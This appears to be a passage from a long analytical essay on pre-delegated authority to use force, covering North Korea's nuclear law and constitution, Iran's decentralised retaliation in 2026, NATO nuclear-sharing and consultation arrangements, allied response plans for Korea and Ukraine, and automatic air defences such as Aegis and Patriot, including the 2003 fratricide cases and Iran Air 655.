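In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces. It reaffirmed that Kim Jong Un alone decides on nuclear use, but also covered the case in which he might be unable to. If the command and control system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads this as a signal that killing the leadership would not neutralise the arsenal. South Korea and the United States had simulated such decapitation strikes in joint exercises.

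North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and the South Korean government made the new version public in May. As translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89 places command of the nuclear forces with the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top policy-making body. The chairman, Kim Jong Un, "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization".

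| | Law of 2022 | Constitution of 2026, Article 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an order or an option? | An order: a strike "shall" follow | An option: the chairman "may" delegate |
| Trigger | An attack that endangers command and control | None stated |
| Who acts? | Not stated in that provision | The state nuclear command organization |
| Target | The hostile forces | None stated |

Much of the press confused the constitutional revision with the earlier nuclear policy law. Aris (2026), in *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike*, reported that the country had amended its constitution to codify an automatic response to an attempt to kill Kim. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* described a constitutional revision, then cited the "automatically and immediately" rule from the nuclear policy law. That wording was more than three years old, and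 the translated Article 89 contains nothing like it. The Institute for the Study of War used "may" in its table but wrote in its commentary that the chairman "should" delegate, which would make delegation a duty rather than an option.

Specialists also disagree about how new the constitutional clause is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. *Quick Take* (2026), published by 38 North, which specialises in North Korea, argues that the clause very probably just makes public an arrangement that has most likely existed for years. Both can be right, because the 2022 law implied that someone would carry out the plan without Kim, but the published provision did not specify who.

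#### What "automatically" could mean

The law does not prove that North Korea has a machine like Perimeter. *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein 2022), published a month before the law passed, describes ways Kim could extend his launch authority, based on an 18-month study with more than 20 interviews. One of these, "automaticity", is an order recorded in advance that Kim himself would transmit if he feared an attack was about to remove him. This suits one-man rule because nobody else can make the decision, but it fails if a missile hits Kim before he sends the order.

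Smith and Bernstein distinguished pre-delegation from plain delegation, in which Kim himself decides to use nuclear weapons and leaves only the details to his officers. Article 89 is broad enough to allow either. They thought pre-delegation would most likely begin with a crisis rather than apply from day to day.

Besides the danger of a mistaken launch, pre-delegation would carry a political risk for Kim. Officers with conditional authority would presumably hold ready-to-use weapons, and he has replaced senior officers at an exceptionally high rate, which may mean he does not trust them. Naming a political successor instead would create a rival, who might hold fire to survive. Smith and Bernstein suggest that Kim might let front-line units decide whether to fire short-range weapons while he keeps control of the long-range ones.

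They also outline a system in which one organisation stores the warheads and another the missiles, so that no one can use a complete weapon without Kim. If North Korea does this in peacetime, a surprise attack could trigger its legal requirement for an immediate strike before it has assembled any weapons to carry one out.

Under the 2022 law, an attack can trigger nuclear retaliation if it puts command and control "in danger", even if Kim is not killed. A conventional strike on a communications bunker early in a war might do that. South Korea's own plans include precision strikes on missile launchers and decision-making bodies. If Pyongyang means what it published, those strikes could set off the nuclear response they are intended to prevent. But Kim wrote the law, so it cannot bind him very tightly, and Davenport doubts that it would inhibit Pyongyang if circumstances called for a different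 policy.

### Iran's advance instructions

Iran delegated authority to retaliate with missiles and drones to units of the Revolutionary Guards, which control the country's ballistic missiles and answered only to the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran had long prepared for the killing of its leaders. It learned from its war with Iraq in the 1980s that units fought better when they could launch missiles and rockets without senior approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). After watching Iraq's forces collapse in 2003, the Guards developed a "mosaic" defence, which gave each of the 31 provinces its own headquarters and chain of command. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* dates the reorganisation to around 2009.

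Shortly before the war, Khamenei also named four layers of successors for each post he filled personally, and authorised a small circle to make decisions if he died or lost contact, according to a New York Times article summarised in Khaleej Times' *Khamenei tasks Larijani to run Iran in case of attacks or assassination*. Reuters (2026) reported that the Guards had delegated authority far down the ranks, leaving mid-ranking officers with the power to attack neighbouring states.

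The strikes of 28 February killed Khamenei, the head of the Guards and other senior commanders. Iran fired back at Israel and at targets across the Gulf. On 1 March two drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. That day Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, told Al Jazeera that "what happened in Oman was not our choice". He said military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on "general instructions" given in advance, according to the transcription in The Week's *Has Iran's elite force split up?*.

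#### Was it a plan or a loss of control?

Six days later President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of three men on the interim leadership council, apologised to the neighbours that Iran had struck. He said that the armed forces, with their commanders gone, had "acted on their own initiative". MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026) translates him as saying that they were "leaderless and had to act independently". His explanation differs from Araghchi's, because a unit that follows instructions written before the war is not acting on its own initiative, even if nobody is supervising it.

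*Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026), an opinion piece by the journalist Mardo Soghom for the Middle East Forum, rejects the account of the strikes that Tehran gave in its apology. Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the United Arab Emirates on the first day, and it attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. Soghom argues that disorganised units would have launched scattered attacks, so the strikes must have followed a regional plan.

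Iranian officials had announced something close to such a plan. The New Arab's *If US attacks, Iran says it will strike US bases* (2026) reported that on 7 February Araghchi threatened to strike American bases in the region if the United States attacked, while insisting that this would not be an attack on the host countries. Lokmat Times' *Iran will not sit idly by as US attacks our people* (2026) reproduced his post from the first day of the war, in which he said he was "regretful that targets are located in friendly states". The post does not read as if he was surprised by forces that had acted on their own.

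Soghom's evidence weakens Pezeshkian's account much more than Araghchi's. If every unit already had a target list and an order to fire when war began, they could have launched hundreds of weapons at about the same time without a live command from Tehran. The opening salvoes are therefore good evidence of central planning before the war, but not good evidence of central control during it.

Some evidence from the second day suggests that control had weakened. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report* (2026) counted only four separate missile barrages against Israel in the 24 hours to the afternoon of 1 March, after at least 20 on 28 February, and judged that units might be struggling to coordinate. It also attributed the fall to strikes on missile launchers, so the fall alone does not prove that control had weakened. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute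 for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the continuing barrages implied command and control still worked. Iran most likely planned the opening attacks centrally and then had only partial control over what followed. It is not known whether the drones at Duqm were part of that plan or a result of confusion.

#### What happened to the target limits?

If Araghchi was telling the truth, the limit failed because of its wording. Iran has not published the instructions, but "general" instructions would leave a unit to pick its own targets, and he said the government had "already told" the forces to be careful about the targets they chose. A drone crew would not know from a warning to be careful that Oman was off limits. A government that wants to spare a mediator has to name it before the war, because an isolated unit may never receive a later correction.

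If the attacks were planned down to the individual target, Iran's forces hit what their leaders wanted and did not exceed the authority delegated to them. The case would then show that advance instructions give a government an excuse. Oman could not inspect the orders, so it could not tell an unwanted strike from a deliberate one that Tehran later regretted.

The rule may also have expanded without anyone disobeying it. Later in March, Araghchi said that Iran had targeted American forces "wherever" they gathered, including near urban areas, because they had moved out of their bases and into hotels (Dawn, 2026). A rule that allows attacks on American forces sounds narrow while they are on a desert base, but it allows attacks on a city once they move into one.

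*Why did Iran's president apologise?* (Azmi, 2026) reports that Pezeshkian suggested the units had been operating under "fire at will" instructions. If so, they had almost no limit on their targets. The leadership council later tried to impose one by telling the forces not to attack neighbouring countries "unless attacks on us are carried out from those countries", as quoted in Argus Media's *Iran says to halt strikes on neighbours unless attacked* (2026).

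That exception required someone to decide where an attack had come from, and Iranian officials disagreed about this. General Abolfazl Shekarchi, the armed forces' spokesman, said after the apology that Iran had hit only countries that had given America space to attack it. By his account, the forces had never broken the new rule and could carry on. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) reported that the American strikes had not come from the Gulf states under attack.

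Qatar and the United Arab Emirates said they intercepted more missiles that afternoon. Azmi suggests continued attacks would point either to broken communications or to commanders who refused to hold back. A few hours is too short a time to tell, since an isolated unit might not yet have received the order.

Even a unit that received an order to stop might have questioned who had the right to give it. The Guards had answered to Khamenei alone. He was the one person whose order to stop they would certainly have recognised, and he was killed in the attack that brought the advance instructions into use. The council that replaced him had no comparable hold over them. Two months into the war, Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026) reported that Iran still had no single, undisputed arbiter at the top.

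## What authority to respond have states given to allies?

Eisenhower's generals and Iran's missile units took their advance authority from their own governments. An alliance brings in a second government, which has its own forces and territory and may not want the same war. States have dealt with this in four ways that are easy to confuse:

- One state lets another use its weapons, as the United States did when it supplied nuclear warheads for European missiles.
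- Several states give a shared commander authority in advance. Some officials thought NATO's top general in Europe had such authority over nuclear weapons.
- A state promises to respond if somebody attacks its ally, as NATO's members do in Article 5 of their treaty.
- Two allies agree beforehand how one of them will retaliate and how the other will help, as South Korea and the United States did in 2013.

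Only a commander shared by the allies would hold pre-delegated authority in the full sense. An ally that has been lent a warhead may still need permission to fire it. A promise to respond leaves the decision with the government that made it. NATO's Article 5, for example, requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary", which could range from sending an army to sending medical supplies. South Korea needs nobody's permission to defend itself, so an agreement about its retaliation can restrain it or bring it help, but does not give it a new right.

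### Norstad's two jobs

Feaver and Geers write that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, General Norstad had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. They mention this in a single sentence and do not say who granted the authority. Norstad held two commands in Europe. He answered to the president for the American one, and as NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) he also answered to all the member governments through the North Atlantic Council, where each has a seat.

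The American commander in Europe almost certainly got his authority to use nuclear weapons from the president. Eisenhower's Instructions covered him, whereas NATO's members had never settled how they would authorise nuclear use. *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of NATO's nuclear decision-making based on declassified papers, describes how confused senior officials were about the procedure. In 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, the head of West Germany's armed forces, held that the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) needed the Council's unanimous approval. General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, thought that the Council would decide once the president had released the weapons to him, though he later hinted that he would have gone straight to the countries concerned. In July 1962 General Maxwell Taylor told Kennedy that the procedure had never been officially defined. Norstad's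 successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, was asked at an exercise in 1966 what he did with requests to use nuclear weapons, and said that he put them on the Secretary General's desk.

None of this would have stopped Norstad from acting as an American general, with American troops and weapons. Any protection the allies had came from a clause in his American orders. The State Department's copy of the instructions for Europe makes both defence and retaliation from allied soil subject to "applicable agreements or understandings, if any" with the host government. The words "if any" meant that the clause did not protect a government that had negotiated nothing beforehand.

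Norway asked for an agreement that nobody would use allied atomic weapons against targets on Norwegian territory without its government's approval. Norstad replied in March 1960 that commanders would obtain prior approval "to the maximum practicable extent", which left them to decide what was practicable.

The allies could hardly bargain over an authority they did not know about. American officials wanted to keep them unaware of it because Dulles feared that they would restrict or expel American forces if they learned of the Instructions. According to Feaver and Geers, at the June 1958 meeting where Dulles raised this fear, Eisenhower dwelt on the weakness of coalitions, which he called largely the secret of Napoleon's success, and said that civil authorities must be expected to seek control.

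Part of the secret was already public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defence of the continent, had told an American news magazine that the president had approved the use of any weapon "if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". The National Security Archive finds that the interview drew little reaction until the New York Times picked it up a year later. About a month before the Times story, Partridge's command had received a message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject, but he thought it unclear whether the message applied to his command and disregarded it. The Pentagon then issued more precise rules against public comment. The mild reaction to the interview is only weak evidence that Dulles was wrong, since Partridge's warheads would have exploded over North America and not over Germany. Dulles's fear had some basis. In 1966 President Charles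 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and ordered American forces to leave, although he objected to American control of the alliance in general and not to the Instructions, whose text was still secret.

### Two keys for one weapon

In December 1957 NATO agreed that the United States would store nuclear warheads in Europe and hand them to allied forces in wartime. The ally would supply the missile or aircraft. Under this arrangement, called dual-key or two-key control, either government could prevent a launch, the Americans by keeping the warhead and the ally by forbidding its own troops to fire.

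A two-key arrangement is nearly the reverse of pre-delegation, because it requires decisions from two governments, while pre-delegation is meant for when a commander cannot get a decision from even one. A president could in principle authorize a general in advance to release the warheads if Washington could no longer be reached, but this would not change whatever arrangements the ally's government had made for its own key. Some Europeans worried that their governments' control might be too weak, because their units could end up firing on SACEUR's orders without first asking their own capitals.

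An ally's degree of control depended on what it could withhold. Italy had a key for the Jupiter missiles on its soil and wanted the same control over every nuclear weapon based there. American officials offered a vague sentence about NATO plans and procedures, but gave way when the Italians were not satisfied. Britain had an understanding that the president and the prime minister would talk to each other and reach a joint decision before certain forces based in Britain used American nuclear weapons.

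In 1983, before American cruise missiles arrived in Britain, ministers considered asking for a physical key as well. They decided against it, partly because the request would suggest that Britain had lost confidence in the Americans and partly because Italy would then want one too. The missiles also raised a smaller question that turned out to be easier to settle. Crews were supposed to drive them off their bases before firing, so somebody had to authorise the move. NATO's procedures required consultation with the British government, but if a nuclear attack appeared imminent SACEUR could disperse the missiles on standing authority. The British accepted this. They were willing to delegate the step that kept the weapons alive while keeping a say in the step that used them. (A Senate report of 1985 pointed out that the drive itself gave the host a potential veto, since the convoys would need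 the cooperation of national authorities.)

SACEUR still also serves as an American commander. In April 2025 General Christopher Cavoli, who then held both posts, told a Senate committee that he held American nuclear weapons as the American commander and, when instructed, would "pass them to myself as the Supreme Allied Commander". Aircraft from several NATO countries would then deliver them. Edelman and Miller (2025) quote him in *To Preserve Extended Nuclear Deterrence in Europe an American Should be SACEUR* to argue that the arrangement would not survive if a European held the post. Cavoli said that the transfer would follow agreement by the United States "and the rest of the nations", but his testimony leaves open whether one of NATO's 32 members could block it.

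### Nuclear air defence over Canada

Canada came nearer than any other ally to giving the United States permission in advance. In the early 1950s the United States wanted to keep nuclear weapons on Canadian territory and fly nuclear-armed bombers over it. After watching the fighting in Korea, Canadian officials had strong reservations about a war that started with an attack on American forces elsewhere. But *No Annihilation Without Representation* recounts that they were ready to promise that the United States need not consult or even notify them if the Soviet Union attacked any part of North America or another NATO member. Because this condition depended on where the attack fell, the two governments would not have to argue about whether it had been met.

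Air defence needed Canadian consent because an American president could not by himself authorise nuclear explosions above Ontario. The two countries set up a joint air-defence command, NORAD, in 1957. In 1963 Canada, under Prime Minister Lester Pearson, agreed to take American nuclear warheads for its own anti-aircraft missiles and interceptors, on terms that required both governments to approve their use. As foreign minister in 1954, Pearson had answered Dulles's talk of instant retaliation with the slogan "No annihilation without consultation".

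The Cuban missile crisis tested the American part of this arrangement. General John Gerhart, NORAD's commander, had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain cases. But a plan for war with Cuba allowed only high-explosive warheads around Florida, and on 26 October 1962 he asked the Joint Chiefs whether the plan overrode his authority. They told him to use only conventional weapons there unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated a wider attack.

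Gerhart had also warned them that most of his Nike-Hercules missile batteries had no high-explosive warheads. When the Pentagon checked, it found two at each of 34 sites, according to the National Security Archive. The battalion on its way to Miami had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, so its crews could have obeyed the order. Had the Joint Chiefs sent the same order to the rest of the country, most batteries would have had almost nothing to fire. Whoever delegates authority can restrict the choice of weapons during a crisis only if the delegate has less destructive ones to use. Gerhart, an American general, also commanded Canada's air defences, but the whole exchange was between him and his American superiors.

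### When may American forces defend someone else's?

American practice for conventional weapons starts from the Standing Rules of Engagement, a partly public document that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issued in 2005. A unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend his own unit, and other American forces nearby, against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one, and he needs no order to do so. Only the president or the secretary of defense may authorise the defence of another country's forces, known as "collective self-defence".

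Suppose an American destroyer and a Philippine patrol boat are sailing together when a third ship opens fire on the patrol boat. If Washington has designated Philippine forces as ones to defend, the American captain can shoot at once. If it has not, he must ask, and the patrol boat may sink while he waits. (He may shoot immediately if the attacker also threatens the destroyer, which in a close fight it very well might.)

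This does delegate authority in advance, but to the American captain rather than the ally. Top leaders make the designation, and the captain judges the attack from the ship's bridge. As in his own defence, he may fire at whoever is attacking. His force must be proportionate, and he may pursue an attacker only while it remains a threat. The permission therefore covers stopping the attack but not punishing the government behind it.

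The authority to defend a Philippine ship is held above the captain because of the political consequences. The captain can presumably judge the danger to that ship as well as the danger to an American one. But an American ship that defends an ally may join a fight that the ally started and that the American ship could have avoided. International law separately requires that the victim ask for help.

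### South Korea's plan of 2013

In March 2010 a South Korean warship, the Cheonan, sank with the loss of 46 sailors. That November North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island near the sea border, and killed two marines and two civilians. After the shelling, the South Korean and American military chiefs began work on a joint plan for attacks that fell short of war. General Jung Seung-jo, chairman of the South Korean Joint Chiefs, and General James Thurman, the American who led the two countries' combined command, signed it on 22 March 2013. *Officials Sign Plan to Counter North Korean Threats* (2013), the command's announcement, calls the plan "South Korean-led, U.S.-supported" and mentions "procedures for consultation and action".

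A South Korean spokesman told Stars and Stripes, the American military's newspaper, that the plan could not be released. A defence ministry spokesman told VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster, that under the plan South Korea would lead the response to a limited provocation and could request American support, for which various scenarios had been worked out in advance.

It is unclear how binding that support is. Yang Uk, a South Korean defence analyst, told VOA that the United States could previously have declined to help in anything less than all-out war, but would now respond automatically if asked. No official said the response would be automatic, and procedures for consultation would have little purpose if the United States had to agree. More likely, the two staffs agreed which forces would do what, so that the United States could act quickly once it decided to help.

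The United States had reasons to want the plan as a way to restrain South Korea. South Korean media reported that the signing slipped from January because US officials worried that an aggressive response could grow into full-scale war and conflict with the rules of engagement that the US-led UN Command applies under the armistice. In the weeks before the signing, South Korea had said publicly that it would hit the source of an attack, the forces supporting it and their command post. If the United States promised to help, it could expect to hear about the targets beforehand. It may have accepted a firmer commitment in return for some influence over how far South Korea would go, but outsiders can't tell how much influence it got without seeing the plan's text.

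### Ukraine's staged response

The plan for Ukraine would apply to a ceasefire that does not yet exist. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine and its Western partners had agreed how to respond to persistent Russian violations. The article, which cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, also ran in The Irish Times as *Ukraine agrees western military response for enforcing any ceasefire with Russia* (2026). Reuters' *Ukraine agrees to multi-tiered ceasefire enforcement plan with Europe and US* (2026) repeated the story and said Reuters could not immediately verify it.

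In the reported version, a violation would bring a response within 24 hours, starting with a diplomatic warning and any action the Ukrainian army needed to take to halt it. If the fighting continued, forces from the "coalition of the willing", a group of mostly European countries, would intervene. If the violation grew into a larger attack, a Western-backed force involving the US military would respond 72 hours after the first breach.

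The earlier truces explain the stages. Under the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, international monitors could record violations but had no power to enforce the ceasefires, which kept collapsing.

| Limit | South Korean plan | Reported plan for Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A limited North Korean provocation | A persistent Russian violation, with later stages if it continues or expands |
| Attribution | Nothing public | US-led monitoring of the front line; nothing public on who rules that Russia is to blame |
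| Timing | "Immediately"; no public end date | Within 24 hours, then up to 72 hours after the first breach |
| Target | Nothing public | Nothing public |
| Means | South Korean forces, with American support on request | A warning and Ukraine's army, then coalition forces, then a force involving the US military |
| Reporting or recall | Consultation procedures, contents secret | Nothing public |

Each plan deters through its public part. North Korea and Russia can learn that a response will come and roughly who would carry it out, but not what it would hit.

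Attribution would pose different problems in the two places. DW's *New US, South Korea pact* lists the incidents the Korean plan was meant to deter, including the shelling of border islands and incursions across the sea border. Within minutes, radar can locate the gun that fired a shell. The sinking of the Cheonan was harder to attribute. It took a multinational investigation to conclude that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship, and North Korea still denied it, so an "immediate" response would have rested on a guess about who was responsible.

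Along Ukraine's front line of about 1,400 kilometres, it would be hard to decide which breach counts. The American stage begins 72 hours after the "initial breach", but there would probably be some shooting every day even during a truce, and each side would blame the other for starting it. Russia could also avoid triggering the third stage by keeping its violations small, or by halting them after two days and then starting again. Seventy-two hours is a very long time for anyone under attack, but the long intervals give governments time to meet and decide, which suggests that they never intended to hand over the decision.

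By late November 2026 even the outline was in doubt. The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) reported that American negotiators had privately ruled out both troops and bases in Ukraine. American aircraft could still strike from elsewhere, but LBC's *British troops ‘preparing to defend themselves’ against Russian attack in Ukraine* reported that the White House had resisted any commitment to intervene if Russia attacked the European-led force, and had offered that force only intelligence and logistics. British soldiers in Ukraine could return fire if Russia attacked them, but they had no promise that American forces would fight on their behalf.

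UNITED24 Media's *European Leaders Back Multinational Force and Binding Security Guarantees for Ukraine* reported that Germany, France and Britain had joined Ukraine in supporting legally binding guarantees. Their governments had not yet set in law which countries would send troops, under what mandate, and how those troops would respond to a violation. President Volodymyr Zelensky said of the proposed arrangement, "This has to be on paper", and added that he had not yet seen such steps on paper. The February report is therefore best read as describing a plan that officials discussed in some detail but that no government has publicly adopted.

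### Why allies are consulted but seldom decide

The oldest obstacle to sharing authority over nuclear weapons is the number of allies involved. NATO had fifteen members in the early 1960s, and giving each a say in firing the weapons also meant giving each a way to block their use. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed that all fifteen decide by consensus in peacetime and that five decide by majority vote in war. Under his rule, three countries without nuclear weapons could have outvoted the United States and Britain and ordered them to use theirs. Norstad, by then retired, suggested a small voting group whose dissenters could hold back any nuclear forces they had not already committed to NATO. His proposal was more realistic, but it meant accepting that a vote cannot make a country fire.

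The Athens Guidelines, which NATO adopted in May 1962, provided for less consultation the more serious the attack. In a nuclear attack, the chance to consult would be "extremely limited". In a large conventional attack, the allies "anticipated" consultation, and for more ambiguous aggression that conventional forces could not hold, they agreed to consult in the Council first. All of this applied "time and circumstances permitting", a phrase very close to the one in Eisenhower's Instructions. The 1985 American report concluded that this caveat made consultation optional.

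American officials had a serious argument for keeping it that way. In the late 1960s the Canadian and British representatives proposed that the Council should be able to veto nuclear use even after the president had released the weapons. Washington replied that an enemy could then paralyse NATO's response by destroying one channel of communication. This extends the fear of decapitation to several governments, because an enemy could cut off, frighten or bribe any government whose consent was necessary.

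Consultation can also warn the enemy. Early in 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told some of its station chiefs to look for signs of a NATO nuclear attack. Its instructions described the alliance's nuclear consultations at length and mostly correctly. A Soviet leader who learned that fourteen governments were discussing a nuclear strike would have had a strong reason to attack first. Messages also travelled so slowly in exercises that commanders had to give notice of a request before sending it.

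Some allied officials saw advantages in leaving the decision to Washington. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government did not want a share in it, because voters who knew that Denmark could influence it would press hard for a no. West Germany badly wanted to be consulted, since much of the war would have happened on its land. But its officials saw that a delayed decision might lead to more destruction in the country's interior than a quick one, and that giving several countries a veto would make deterrence less credible.

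Hardly any ally has obtained the power to start a response. The power allies have won is nearly always to block the use of their own airfields, missiles or airspace. In a 1971 written arrangement with West Germany, the British prime minister undertook to consult the chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, "but not to secure the agreement of" the chancellor. Until 1986, France refused to promise West Germany even consultation about short-range missiles that might have landed on German soil, and it never settled how that consultation would work.

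The Northwood Declaration of July 2025 likewise gave neither Britain nor France a veto over the other's nuclear weapons or any right to order their use. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, and President Emmanuel Macron declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. They agreed that their nuclear forces, while independent, could coordinate, and they set up a joint steering group to oversee that coordination. If a submarine commander from either country lost contact with home in a war, his authority would still have to come from his own government, whatever the two staffs had planned together.

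## How much may automatic defences do on their own?

Navies and armies have given machines standing permission to shoot down incoming weapons because there is so little time to respond. Allied governments expected to need hours to consult one another about firing, but when a missile flying just above the waves at airliner speed comes over the horizon, a warship's crew has about a minute and a half before it hits, and far less if it is supersonic. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, calls such automatic defence a "half-century-old reality". Its examples include the American systems Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot, which can fire under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for each shot.

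### How a crew sets the limits

Aegis links the radars, computers and missiles on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. A ship's crew writes "doctrine statements", rules that set how the computer responds to a track, an object the radar is following. For example, a statement might cover any track that is coming from the north, within 20 miles, below 500 feet, faster than 500 knots and not sending a friendly identification signal.

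The captain also decides how much the computer may do when a track matches the statement. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the options in *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons. In the most manual mode, a person handles each engagement. In the intermediate modes, the computer does more of the preparation, but a person still fires. In the mode called Auto-Special, the ship fires at whatever matches the statement unless somebody stops it. A key-operated switch can block all firing.

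Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar and an effective range of about a mile. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one in the Red Sea against a Houthi cruise missile that was about a mile away. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers that distance in six seconds, so the crew has to decide earlier, when it switches the gun to automatic.

Patriot is the US Army's truck-mounted missile system for defending an area on land. Its crew can let the computer fire by itself at ballistic missiles, which fly steeply and fast in a way few other things do, and leave decisions about aircraft to a person.

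All six limits from the ship's captain's orders have a place in these settings:

| Limit | Where the crew sets it |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The speed, height, course and range that a track must match |
| Attribution | Friendly identification signals, where the system can read them; nothing identifies the country that fired |
| Timing | From the moment somebody switches on automatic mode until somebody switches it off |
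| Target | The sector, and the kind of track, such as missiles but not aircraft |
| Means | Which weapon fires, and how many missiles it sends at each target |
| Reporting or recall | A display of the tracks, an order to hold fire and, for some missiles, a command to self-destruct in flight |

Eisenhower's generals lost their authority when they regained contact with the president. An automatic gun has no such lapse unless a person remembers to switch it off. Attribution has also shrunk to a single question, whether the object is friendly, and a missing answer proves little. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is as silent as an enemy one. (Phalanx does not ask at all, and judges a target by how it moves.)

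Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules, so engineers can later work out why the software did what it did. Investigators had to do this twice after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base there, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the soldiers fired in what they thought was self-defence.

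A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, but the board thought it should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The battery received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly, most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without any warning to the crew, and the battery's soldiers had not loaded the codes for one of the identification modes. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider air traffic around them.

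The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A person made the decision, but he had no independent information he could use to question the label on his screen. He was in much the same position as the officers in the Perimeter bunker.

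On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 flying over Iraq. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that Patriot operators had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile. In Scharre's reconstruction, however, the screens showed a missile that did not exist, probably because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. The launchers were on standby, and an officer ordered them to "ready" as a precaution. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the computer was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

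The machine was already authorised to shoot, so once the order to get ready made it able to, it needed no further command. The officer seems to have thought the order kept his options open, as it would have if he had been commanding soldiers with rifles.

In a January 2005 report, a task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. But it found that the system's largely automatic operation was suited to a heavy missile attack, not to the Iraq war. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, creating possibly millions of chances for the radars to misidentify a friendly aircraft as an enemy.

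Suppose there were a million such chances and the system got one in 100,000 wrong. Even that excellent error rate would produce ten false alarms, more than the number of real missiles. An operator who knew only this would have reason to doubt any given alarm, but one trained for a mass attack would have reason to believe it. The settings were the same in both wars, and the number of friendly aircraft made the difference. A commander who sets the trigger therefore has to consider what else will be in the sky as well as what an enemy missile looks like.

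The task force sensibly wanted operators to have more involvement and control, but a person who has watched a screen for hours while nothing happens is poorly placed to overrule the system in seconds. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, traced them partly to crews who trusted the automation without questioning it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue more generally that supervision turns into rubber-stamping under realistic conditions, and the Tornado case supports that argument. In the F/A-18 case, by Scharre's account, the supervisor did not realise he was approving anything, which is worse than rubber-stamping.

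### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire, not the ship's computer. He made it about seven minutes after the aircraft took off, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had told his superior beforehand that he intended to fire.

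The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recordings. The airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but men in the ship's control room reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator who saw the military code had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, which Iran's air force also used, and picked up a different aircraft. Fogarty attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which unconsciously led them to interpret the data to match.

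Later analysts have suggested another source of the error. The computers had changed the airliner's track number and given its old number to an American warplane that was descending far away. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have been given the warplane's. Either way, the crew had the wrong information even though the ship's sensors had the right data. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had looked at the same airliner and judged that it was no threat.

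Rogers had much more time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait and could consult a senior officer. Neither advantage helped, because both men relied on the same mistaken reports. A human in the loop can catch a machine's error only if he has another way to learn the facts, and he can add errors of his own.

Whether the ship would have done better in automatic mode depends on the doctrine statement in use. Aegis would not have fired at an airliner passing 12,000 feet if the statement had been limited to low, fast missiles, but it might have fired sooner than Rogers did if the statement had covered any aircraft that approached without giving a friendly signal.

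### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define a level that is always appropriate. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and did not ban any particular weapon.

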